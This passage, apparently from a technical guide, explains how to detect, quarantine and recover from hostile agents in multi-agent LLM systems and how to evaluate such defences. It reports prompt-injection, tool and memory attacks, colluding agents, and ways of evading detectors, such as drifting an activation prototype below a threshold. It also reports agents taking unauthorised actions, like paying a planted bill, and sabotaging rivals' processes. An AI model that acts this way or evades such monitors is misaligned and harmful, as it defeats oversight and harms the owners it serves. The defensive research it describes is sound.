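Models from different developers also make overlapping errors, so combining them is only a partial remedy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, which suggests that the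 problem won't disappear as models improve.

No vote can succeed when every voter is wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17. How often this happens depends partly on the question format. Every model failed on ten of 79 science questions when the models had to write their own answers, but on none of the 79 in multiple-choice form. An owner who tests voters only on multiple-choice questions may therefore overestimate how well they make up for one another's errors.

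Mixing models of unequal quality can make a vote worse than its best member. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier set. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) found that the vote of three models drawn from a pool of 30 beat the best of the three in only about 10% of cases. The figure was 19% when Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, which is closer to what an owner could do.

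These comparisons included no hostile agents. An owner who uses voting for protection can accept a small loss of accuracy to avoid depending on one model that might be compromised. A loss of 10 points is large, but choosing models of similar accuracy should reduce it. Among such models, Chen found that combining three different ones beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points, although the gain varied with how he divided the samples.

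The developer's name is only a rough guide to which models fail differently. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that model family was the main source of shared errors among models that answer questions about images. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did, though that comparison covers very few models. An owner can find out which models fail differently on a particular job by giving every candidate the same few hundred tasks with known answers and counting how often they fail on the same ones.

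The owner should also run the same attacks on every candidate model, because two models that rarely make the same mistake in normal use may still be vulnerable to the same attack. The LoopTrap experiments, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were vulnerable to different kinds of prompt, suggest that a mixed group would be harder to compromise all at once. But an attacker who knows which models are in the group can write a separate message for each, and needs to compromise only enough of them to win the vote.

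## Verifying agents, removing hostile ones and repairing the damage

A vote can overrule a hostile agent, but the agent stays in the group and can try again. To remove it, the owner must first identify it. It helps to check separately who sent a message, whether its content is true, and whether the sender is behaving normally, because an agent can pass some of these checks and fail another. A robot with a dirty sensor may send messages under its own name and drive as usual but wrongly report that aisle four is empty. A hostile robot can report every aisle correctly and still park in another robot's way.

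### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The sender keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes "aisle four" to "aisle five" on the way, the check fails. A valid signature proves that the signer held the private key and that nobody has altered the message since.

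A valid signature doesn't prove that a message is recent. An attacker can record a genuine "aisle four is closed" message and send it again the next day. To prevent this, senders can include a running number in the signed text, and receivers can reject any number they have already seen.

A signature also can't show that the sender is still trustworthy. If a malicious webpage causes a language-model agent to send a false message, the agent's software signs it with the correct key. Signatures would not have stopped the hijacking attacks by Triedman and colleagues, in which genuine agents repeated an attacker's words in their reports. Jing and colleagues list signed prompts as one way to separate an owner's instructions from other text. Signed prompts work only if the agents can't use the owner's key. Otherwise, a deceived agent could sign the attacker's instructions too.

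Signatures are still useful because they stop a hostile agent from sending messages in another agent's name, so evidence of misconduct points to the right agent. Once the owner has identified a hostile agent, signatures also show which messages it sent.

### A lone liar and a lone witness

Two of the August 2026 experiments by Anthropic show why it is hard to judge whether a message is true. In the test with one lying scout among four, Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored a scout once its reports had contradicted those of two others. The second rule works because the scouts' reports overlap enough to expose the liar, but the Sonnet models used that overlap much less effectively than Mythos 5 did.

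In the test with divided information, groups had to give their members' private facts more weight than the facts everyone knew, and only groups running on Mythos 5 usually did so. Anthropic compares this result with research on human groups, whose members often don't mention what only they know, or don't insist on it once a consensus has formed.

In both tests, an agent has to decide what to do when one member disagrees with the rest. Ignoring that member is right in the first test and wrong in the second, so Anthropic argues that just making agents more or less suspicious would fix one problem and worsen the other.

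Making agents suspicious of everybody may not even fix one of them. Suppose robot C reports that aisle four is blocked, and that before the report a blocked aisle and an open one were equally likely. Each robot's report is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. If A and B have also looked and both report that the aisle is open, and reports are wrong 10% of the time, the chance that it is blocked is

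$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1^2}{0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2} = 10\%$$

A more suspicious listener might assume that reports are wrong 40% of the time:

| What the other robots know | Chance of a blocked aisle if 10% of reports are wrong | Chance if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B looked, and both say it is open | 10% | 40% |
| Nobody else has looked | 90% | 60% |

General suspicion makes the listener more likely to believe C when two witnesses contradict it and less likely to believe C when C is the only witness, and both changes make its judgement worse. A better rule is to ask whether the other robots were in a position to know. Their reports count against C if they looked and disagree, but if they haven't looked, their silence is not evidence and one of them should go and look.

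A hostile agent can exploit this rule by claiming to know something that nobody else can check. The listener should therefore ask for evidence, such as a photograph of the aisle, before making a decision that is hard to reverse. If no evidence is available, the sender's record may help, as it does in the blocking rule for bandits. Anthropic points out that agents currently have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. An owner could use ordinary software to record whether earlier reports signed with each key turned out to be true. But a patient attacker can build a good record before it lies.

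### Detecting hostile agents from their messages

When the content of messages is hard to check, the owner can look for unusual behaviour instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, do this with a graph in which each agent is a point and each message channel is an arrow. Their detector runs after every round of discussion:

1. A language model converts each agent's replies, and the messages on each arrow, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
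2. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that wrote to it and the messages they sent. After several updates, the numbers reflect both what the agent said and what it had heard.
3. The network turns these numbers into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The system removes all outgoing arrows from the agents it flags, so they can still receive messages in the next round but can't send any.

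The researchers trained the network on labelled conversations between agents running on GPT-4o mini, then used it on groups running on five models from 2024. The attackers argued for wrong answers, spread harmful instructions from tools, or worked from false entries in their memories. The table shows the share of agents giving wrong or harmful responses after three rounds in star-shaped groups:

| Model | Wrong answers to common-sense questions, no defence | With G-Safeguard | Tool attack, no defence | With G-Safeguard |
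|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 29% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 29% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 34% | 71% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57% | 30% | 17% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 29% | 68% | 25% |

On the common-sense questions, between 25% and 32% of the agents were already wrong before they exchanged any messages, so a rate of about 30% with the detector means that it prevented most of the spread. But tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku did more harm with the defence than without it, in all four arrangements the researchers tested. This may be because the detector cut off honest agents whose messages would have corrected the others. An owner should test a detector on the model it will protect, since a detector that works well on average can still make a particular model's results worse.

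A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on much larger ones. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of bad responses after three rounds from 51% to 12%. However, it can't prevent the initial compromise, and by the time it identifies an attacker, some other agents have usually adopted the attacker's claims.

### Separating attackers from the agents they convinced

*INFA-Guard*, from January 2026, treats these convinced agents as a separate group. It calls an agent infected if it first gave a correct response and later switched to a wrong or harmful one without being attacked directly. In one test, when the researchers dealt only with the attackers, the share of bad responses after three rounds was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than when they also dealt with infected agents.

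The detector gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. It bases them on the agent's latest reply, the average of all its replies, and the change since its previous reply, because a sudden change of position can be a sign of infection. An infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour, so if the detector marks an agent as infected but all its neighbours look honest, it either withdraws the mark or reclassifies a neighbour.

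The system replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like one, and a language model removes malicious content from the infected agents' replies. In randomly connected groups, the share of bad responses after three rounds was:

| Model and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
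| GPT-4o mini, memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, common-sense questions | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 235B, tools | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 235B, memory | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

According to the paper, INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every scenario, but AgentSafe had a lower rate, 0.3%, against the tool attack on Qwen3. The Inspector worked very well in programming groups, but in these experiments with Qwen3 it reduced wrong answers to common-sense questions only from 79.3% to 76.3%.

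Replacing an attacker with a copy of another agent keeps the group at full size, and INFA-Guard's whole procedure increased token use by less than 10%. But the copy keeps the role and memory of the agent it was made from. A team that loses the agent that counts stock might end up with two route planners and no agent counting stock. If the copied agent is secretly hostile, the copy will be hostile too.

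Both detectors need conversations with labelled attackers and must observe at least one round of discussion. Some newer methods try to remove these limits. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) needs no labels, and it explains its decisions, whereas earlier graph detectors give only a yes-or-no result. It looks for agents that depart from the main theme of the discussion, so it could mistake an agent that holds a decisive fact the others lack for a hostile one. *GRAD* (October 2026) assesses an agent's operations before they run and adds specialised detectors as it encounters new kinds of attack.

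### Looking inside the model

A well-written lie can look like any other message. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, presented in July 2026, therefore examine an agent's activations, the numbers that a model's network computes as it writes. Their system, AcMAS, first records activations from agents known to be working normally. It takes the final layer's activations at the last word of each reply, scales them to length 1 and averages them into a prototype μ. It then measures how far the activations h from each new reply point away from that prototype:

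$$\delta = 1 - \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}\cdot\mu$$

AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. It then moves the activations towards the prototype and has the model write the reply again. The size of the correction grows with δ:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12}$$

with λ kept between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.2, for example, the correction covers about a third of the distance to the prototype. At 0.35 or more, it replaces the activations with the prototype entirely.

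The researchers tested AcMAS on four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 30B. The attacks again used prompts, tools and memories, but the malicious prompts imitated the style and format of ordinary ones. In the main comparison, on GPT-OSS-20B, AcMAS caught 92% to 95% of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest ones. It worked almost as well when agents acted at irregular times as when they took turns in rounds. G-Safeguard did much worse without rounds, because its graph depends on agents speaking in a fixed order.

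AcMAS needs access to a model's internal activations. Owners have that access when they run an open-weight model on their own computers, but usually not when they rent a model from another company. A warehouse owner can't inspect a visiting robot this way either. The compromised agents in these tests were ordinary models that had received misleading material, so the results don't show whether activations would expose a model trained to be hostile from the start.

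Xu and colleagues describe defending against attackers that gradually change their activations as an open problem. AcMAS updates the prototype in each round, keeping 70% of the old one and taking 30% from the agents it considers normal. After ten rounds, the original recordings make up only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the prototype. An attacker that stays just under the threshold could pull the prototype towards itself, much as a stubborn agent does in an averaging network. Xu and colleagues suggest updating only from activations classed as normal, but AcMAS already does this, and an attacker below the threshold is classed as normal. A fixed prototype would prevent the drift, but it led to more detection errors in their tests.

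### Most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the agents it flags if hostile agents are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 agents are hostile, and the detector catches 95% of hostile agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average it flags 1.9 hostile agents and 4.9 honest ones, so the share of flagged agents that are hostile is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.95}{2 \times 0.95 + 98 \times 0.05} = \frac{1.9}{6.8} = 28\%$$

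The rates that Xu and colleagues measured for hidden attacks on common-sense questions give similar or worse results for the same 100 agents:

| Detector | Hostile agents caught | Honest agents wrongly flagged | Flagged agents that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS, in rounds | 95% | 4% | 33% |
| AcMAS, irregular times | 94% | 5% | 28% |
| G-Safeguard, in rounds | 82% | 20% | 8% |
| G-Safeguard, irregular times | 55% | 45% | 2% |

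The figures for G-Safeguard come from a competing paper and varied widely between runs. But the problem affects every detector, and it tends not to show up in published tests because they contain so many attackers. Xu and colleagues, for example, compromised up to 40% of the agents. With 40 hostile agents among 100, 93% of the agents flagged by the detector in the example would be hostile.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the 5% error were independent in each round, 40% of honest agents would be flagged at least once within ten rounds. Under the same assumption, requiring a second flag greatly reduces false alarms. A second check of the 6.8 agents flagged once would flag about 1.8 hostile agents and 0.25 honest ones, so 88% of the agents flagged twice would be hostile. In practice, an honest agent with an unusual job may trigger the same detector every time, so the second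 check should use different evidence, such as a task with a known answer.

The number of flags an owner should wait for before removing a robot depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the invented warehouse example, the adversary reduced its victim's output by 35 deliveries an hour. If the adversary makes no deliveries itself, removing a robot after one flag saves 0.28 × 35 = 10 deliveries an hour on average but loses 0.72 × 95 = 68, because most robots flagged once are honest. After a second independent flag, removal saves 31 and loses 11. If a hostile robot could injure somebody, stopping a robot after one flag would make sense, provided the owner can quickly put an honest one back to work.

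### Deletion, quarantine and standby

Deleting an agent permanently stops it from sending messages, but it makes false alarms more harmful and may destroy evidence. It can also disable a team whose members have different jobs. Xu and colleagues tested a team of five agents that answered questions in stages, from finding documents to writing the answer. When G-Safeguard cut off suspected agents, the share of tasks that produced a final answer fell from 96% to 68%. AcMAS corrected suspected agents instead and kept the share at 96%. These figures include wrong answers.

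A quarantined agent can't affect the others, but the owner keeps its memory, files and logs for examination. G-Safeguard partially quarantines an agent by removing its outgoing messages. A full quarantine also blocks the agent's access to tools and shared files, since it could otherwise leave instructions there. Preventive isolation makes quarantine easier because the owner already knows which channels to close.

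A system can put a doubtful agent on standby instead of removing it, so that the agent can return later. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system called AgentRevive that gives each agent one of three states. An active agent writes new replies, an agent on standby writes none but may return, and a terminated agent is removed for good. Each round, a small neural network chooses each agent's state based on its replies, its history and its neighbours' messages. Agents tended to return from standby when their neighbours' messages had become more consistent.

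With Llama 3 8B, AgentRevive averaged 66.2% on six sets of questions, compared with 63.9% for a method that permanently drops weak agents. This supports giving agents a second chance. However, the system was designed mainly for agents that make honest mistakes, and the experiments used at most five agents. The researchers also tried prompts that made agents stubborn or had them defend random answers, and reported that performance fell little.

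Two features make AgentRevive's version of standby risky against a hostile agent. A summary of the agent's previous reply continues to circulate while it is on standby, so a lie can keep spreading. The system also rates an agent as riskier the further it is from the average of the active agents. It could therefore rate an honest agent as risky for being the only one to report the truth, and if most of the active agents were hostile, it would rate the honest ones as riskier.

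A safer form of standby for a suspected attacker would withhold its old messages as well as its new ones until a second check is complete. Another agent can take over its work in the meantime. If the suspected agent passes, it returns with its memory intact. If it fails, the owner can delete it after copying the evidence.

### Restoring memories and shared files

Removing a hostile agent doesn't remove what it has written or started. In Anthropic's conflict over a shared backend, agents set up programs that kept stopping their rivals' processes, and such a program can keep running after the agent that set it up is removed. The owner should stop the agent's background programs, close its accounts, and tell the other agents to reject its signing key. The owner should then pause all changes to shared files and keep a copy of them as evidence.

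The owner then has to decide how far back the damage goes. The date of the first alarm is usually too late a starting point, because the agent may have been hostile before anyone noticed. Jing and colleagues describe research that tries to identify which agent, message and step caused a group of agents to fail. A signed log makes this easier, since it shows who wrote each entry and prevents a hostile agent from blaming another.

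If the log also records what agents read, the owner may not have to discard everything written since the attack began. In the earlier example, six agents wrote 600 entries in a shared memory, and the hostile agent wrote 100 of them. The owner sets those 100 aside. Any entry that another agent wrote after reading one of them is suspect, and so is any entry written after its author read a suspect one. If the search finds 120 suspect entries, the owner can review those and keep the other 380. Without a record of what agents read, the owner would have to check all 500. This method misses false statements that agents passed on in private messages, unless the log includes those too.

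The owner can now restore clean files from a backup, add back the entries that passed review, and restart the other agents with an empty context. The agents have to restart before they regain access to the files, because one that still has a false entry in its context can write it back into the clean memory within minutes. The owner may then mistake the old damage for a new attack. Agents that can edit their own standing instructions also need a clean copy of those, because self-spreading messages stored there were the most infectious in tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

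Restoring a backup can't undo some effects outside the system, such as a pallet sent out on the wrong lorry or a false email delivered to a customer. The owner can instead add a delay before such actions take effect. If a detector usually takes three rounds to identify an attacker, holding outgoing orders for four rounds would let the owner cancel many of the bad ones, though every legitimate order would also leave later.

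## Judging whether the protection works

A defence can look effective because nobody attacked it properly, or because it blocks so much ordinary work that an attacker has little left to exploit. An assessor can check for both by running the same tasks under several conditions, with and without the defence.

### Four conditions, in order

The assessor first tests the system without an attacker to measure how much the defence impairs normal operation. Next, the assessor replaces one agent with one that is faulty but not malicious, such as a robot that moves at random. The assessor then tries known attacks, followed by an attack redesigned or retrained against the defence. The tests that take the least effort come first, so that a defence that ruins ordinary work fails before anyone develops an adapted attack.

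Invented figures for the warehouse robot, in deliveries an hour, could look like this:

| Condition | Without the defence | With the defence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 95 | 92 | −3 |
| Faulty robot | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Known attack | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 60 | 66 | +6 |

An owner who expects the attacker to adapt should count on a gain of 6, not the 20 that a seller could truthfully advertise, and on a loss of 3 in every hour when nobody attacks. The result with the faulty robot already gave reason to expect a smaller gain. A defence that made the victim more tolerant of bad partners in general would probably have gained more than 4 there, so much of the 20 must come from recognising one particular attack.

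The owner needs to know how much performance the system keeps under the adapted attack (66 of 92 deliveries, or 72%), how much it loses in normal use (3 of 95, or 3%), and how much computing the attacker needed.

Pairing runs with and without the attack removes some of the noise from tests of language-model agents. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that debate a question before an orchestrator decides, runs every task both ways with the same model, random seed and starting files. It attributes a wrong answer to the attack only if the run without the attack gave the right one.

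### When attack success and accuracy disagree

Suppose an assessor gives a team 100 tasks and attacks it during each one. Every task then has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | No defence | Cautious defence | Selective defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, attack failed | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Task done, attack succeeded | 70 | 0 | 5 |
| Task not done, attack failed | 5 | 70 | 12 |
| Task not done, attack succeeded | 5 | 0 | 3 |
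| **Task accuracy** | 90% | 30% | 85% |
| **Attack success rate** | 75% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended team has the highest accuracy, and the cautious defence lets the fewest attacks succeed. Most owners would instead want the selective defence, which gets 80 tasks done safely. An assessor should therefore publish all four counts, or at least the share of tasks done safely. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reports a joint measure for the same reason.

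Both kinds of disagreement occur in real tests. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) studied a team in which one agent writes programs and another tests them. Running on GPT-4.1 mini, the team solved 96% of problems without an attack and 97% when an attacker kept inserting a function meant to steal passwords. Every final program contained that function, but the tests checked only whether the program did its job.

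In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), an untrained version of the defence stopped every standard attack by rejecting nearly everything, and it completed none of the harmless tasks. Adapted attacks still succeeded in 12.5% to 37.5% of attempts. Peigné and colleagues' safety instructions also caused excessive refusals, though to a lesser degree, and the researchers found this only when they counted refusals of harmless requests.

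In MADBench, the attack that caused the fewest wrong answers came with the most unauthorised actions. When three of five agents running on GPT-4o pushed the same wrong answer, the team's answer became wrong in 28% of tasks, and agents read or changed something without permission in 49%. When the three told different colleagues different things, the team's answer became wrong in 6% of tasks, and agents acted without permission in 74%. The attack may not have caused all of these actions, since the orchestrator sometimes saved its analysis in a file nobody had asked for. The measure doesn't subtract unauthorised actions that happen without an attack, so an assessor should count those separately.

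### What 120 clean trials prove

If the attack fails in all of 120 independent trials, the true success rate p could still be well above zero. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{120} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 2.5\%$$

If a defense blocks all 120 attacks in a test, the true success rate of those attacks could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who succeeds at that rate has a 92% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent tries. If one of the 120 attacks succeeds, the upper limit rises to 3.9%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no successful attacks, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

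The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated attacks often aren't. *AgentShield* (2026) plants fake tools that only a compromised agent should use. It was tested in 1,728 runs on four models, and no attack on the commercial models escaped detection. But the runs came from 48 attack designs, each repeated in three languages and three times per model. Counting each design as one clean trial gives a limit of 6%, rather than the 0.2% that 1,728 independent successes would suggest. GPT-5 mini refused every attack, so the detector had nothing to catch on that model, and only 43 attacks succeeded on GPT-4o mini.

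No number of trials covers attacks that nobody tried. The 2.5% applies only to new attempts drawn from the same source as the 120.

### The TAMAS benchmark

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, first version November 2025) is a benchmark for groups of language-model agents. It covers education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with a team of four specialised agents for each. It includes 300 attacks, 50 of each of six kinds, and 100 harmless tasks. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 32B, in the AutoGen and CrewAI frameworks.

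The table gives the share of attacks that fully succeeded in AutoGen, averaged over the ten models:

| Threat | Orchestrator assigns work | Agents take fixed turns | Agents hand over freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious order added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request that claims to come from an authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Malicious order hidden in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
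| Byzantine agent giving false or useless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents contradicting each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Two agents colluding | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The low figures for collusion depend on counting an attack as successful only when both hostile agents use their malicious tools. With GPT-4o and fixed turns, both did so in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. If either tool alone can delete a company's records, the 48% figure is the relevant one for that company.

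Kavathekar and colleagues also report that CrewAI teams were safer than AutoGen teams. For teams with an orchestrator, this difference comes from one small Llama model that refused very often in CrewAI. The other six models tested in both frameworks had an average safety score of 30.5 in CrewAI and 30.9 in AutoGen.

TAMAS tests no defences. Its overall score combines safety under attack with performance when nobody attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the user's task gets done during an attack. TAMAS also doesn't run the same attacks on a single agent, although an order added to the user's request might work just as well on one. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 21 evaluations that could have used a single-agent comparison included one.

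### Results on models of 2026

MADBench, from September 2026, compares groups of agents with single agents. False documents changed the debating group's answer only 74% as often as a single agent's. But malicious text in shared files caused unauthorised actions more often in groups. In one case, the task was to update an address, and the planted text asked the agents to read an unrelated bill. A single agent read the bill and ignored it. In a group of five, two agents suggested paying it, the other three agreed during the debate, and the orchestrator paid the bill.

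Newer models did much better against three colluding agents out of five:

| Model | Right answers turned wrong | Tasks with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% | 7% |

The 3.3% is 2 of 61 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 11%. That is still clearly below GPT-4o's rate, but Liu and colleagues report the newer models' results only for this attack.

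In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a team of five agents runs a simulated nuclear power plant while attackers send the agents messages over several turns. With four frontier models, 8.7% to 12.1% of attack sessions ended with the plant losing a critical safety function. This loss can be determined objectively from the simulation, which avoids the errors of using a language model as a judge. The same defences made some models safer and others less safe, as with G-Safeguard.

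### Common faults in published claims

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks is probably the most misleading fault in an evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *AgentSys* (2026), which isolates an agent's memory from outside text and lets only structured data through, was more resistant. Adapted attacks raised the success rate from 0.8% to 2.1%, compared with 31% without a defence, though this result is only for the older GPT-4o mini. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes such tests easier to run by generating new attacks against each defender.

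Many tests include only one hostile agent. In MADBench, GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers was 15% with one colluding agent and 17% with two, but 28% with three. Other tests give the defence the true number of attackers, which would be unknown in practice. An assessor should therefore add one more hostile agent than the defence allows for, and see whether performance declines a little or collapses, as it did for the trimmed mean with a second liar. The number of attackers is even harder to know when agents can start other agents, yet 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited kept the set of agents fixed.

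Detectors are often tested on the same kinds of attack they were trained on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) trained several detectors on one benchmark and ran them on another. They rated a hijacked run as more suspicious than a normal one 47% to 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The same methods scored 74% to nearly 100% when trained on other tasks from the second benchmark. Xu and colleagues found that their activation detector also got worse in a new setting, but recovered once it had 50 to 100 normal records from that setting. *BlindGuard* (2025) trains only on normal conversations, so it needs no examples of attacks, but it too could misjudge a team whose normal work looks different from those conversations.

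### Assessing five coding agents

Suppose a team of AI agents (a planner, two coders, a reviewer and a tester) fixes bugs in an online shop. A short program that no agent can edit merges approved changes. The attacker controls one coder, can post bug reports that every agent reads, knows all the defences, and has a week to revise its attacks. It wants to leak customers' passwords or reduce the number of bugs the team fixes. The owner will accept losing at most 5% of normal output.

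| Defence | Evidence that would satisfy an assessor | Result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: only the merging program can change the shop's code | The system refuses every forbidden action, tried from every agent's account | One forbidden action succeeds |
| Quotas on computing and testing time | One coder asks for 100 times its usual share, and the other four agents finish at least 95% of their usual work | They finish less, or the coder gets around its quota by starting new agents |
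| Review of every change | No leak reaches the shop in 300 distinct attacks written against this reviewer, and the team fixes at least 95% of its usual bugs when nobody attacks | A leak gets through, or too many honest changes don't |
| Redundancy: both coders write each function that handles passwords, and software compares the two | Software flags the hostile coder's version, and the coders seldom share a mistake on tasks with known answers | One bug report makes both coders add the same leak |
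| Detector of hostile agents | It catches most attacks of kinds absent from its training, at a realistic rate of false alarms | It does little better than guessing on a new kind of attack |
| Restoring clean files and memories | The assessor plants a false entry, the owner restores the system, and the entry stays away for a week | Any agent uses the entry again |

Permissions are the easiest defence to verify. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that software can check whether an action is permitted, while a detector has to infer whether an agent has a hidden malicious aim. For example, with five accounts and 40 possible actions, the assessor can try all 200 combinations. This tests only the actions the assessor has listed, so someone also has to look for any that are missing.

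The reviewer needs far more testing because there are so many ways to write a leak. Bowers and colleagues added a security checker to their AI coding team, and it blocked the original attack every time. An assessor who tested only that attack would have approved the checker, but adapted attacks succeeded up to 72% of the time.

Software that compares the two coders' programs will also miss a leak if it checks only the programs' outputs. It has to compare which files and outside addresses each program uses. With only two versions, a difference doesn't show which coder is hostile, so a person has to decide.

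A system can fail even if each defence passes its own test. The planner might copy text from a malicious bug report into its notes and pass it to a coder a day later as an ordinary instruction, and the reviewer might then approve the coder's change to the shop. The assessor therefore has to attack the whole system with every defence switched on, and then switch them off one at a time, as in the isolation tests.

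The owner should run a separate test with the planner as the attacker. In MADBench, a hostile orchestrator achieved its aim in every case, partly because it could carry out actions itself. This planner can't merge code, so the permissions and the reviewer may still stop a leak, but it can keep assigning useless work. If the team fixes almost no bugs during this test, the owner needs a person or a second agent to check the planner's assignments.
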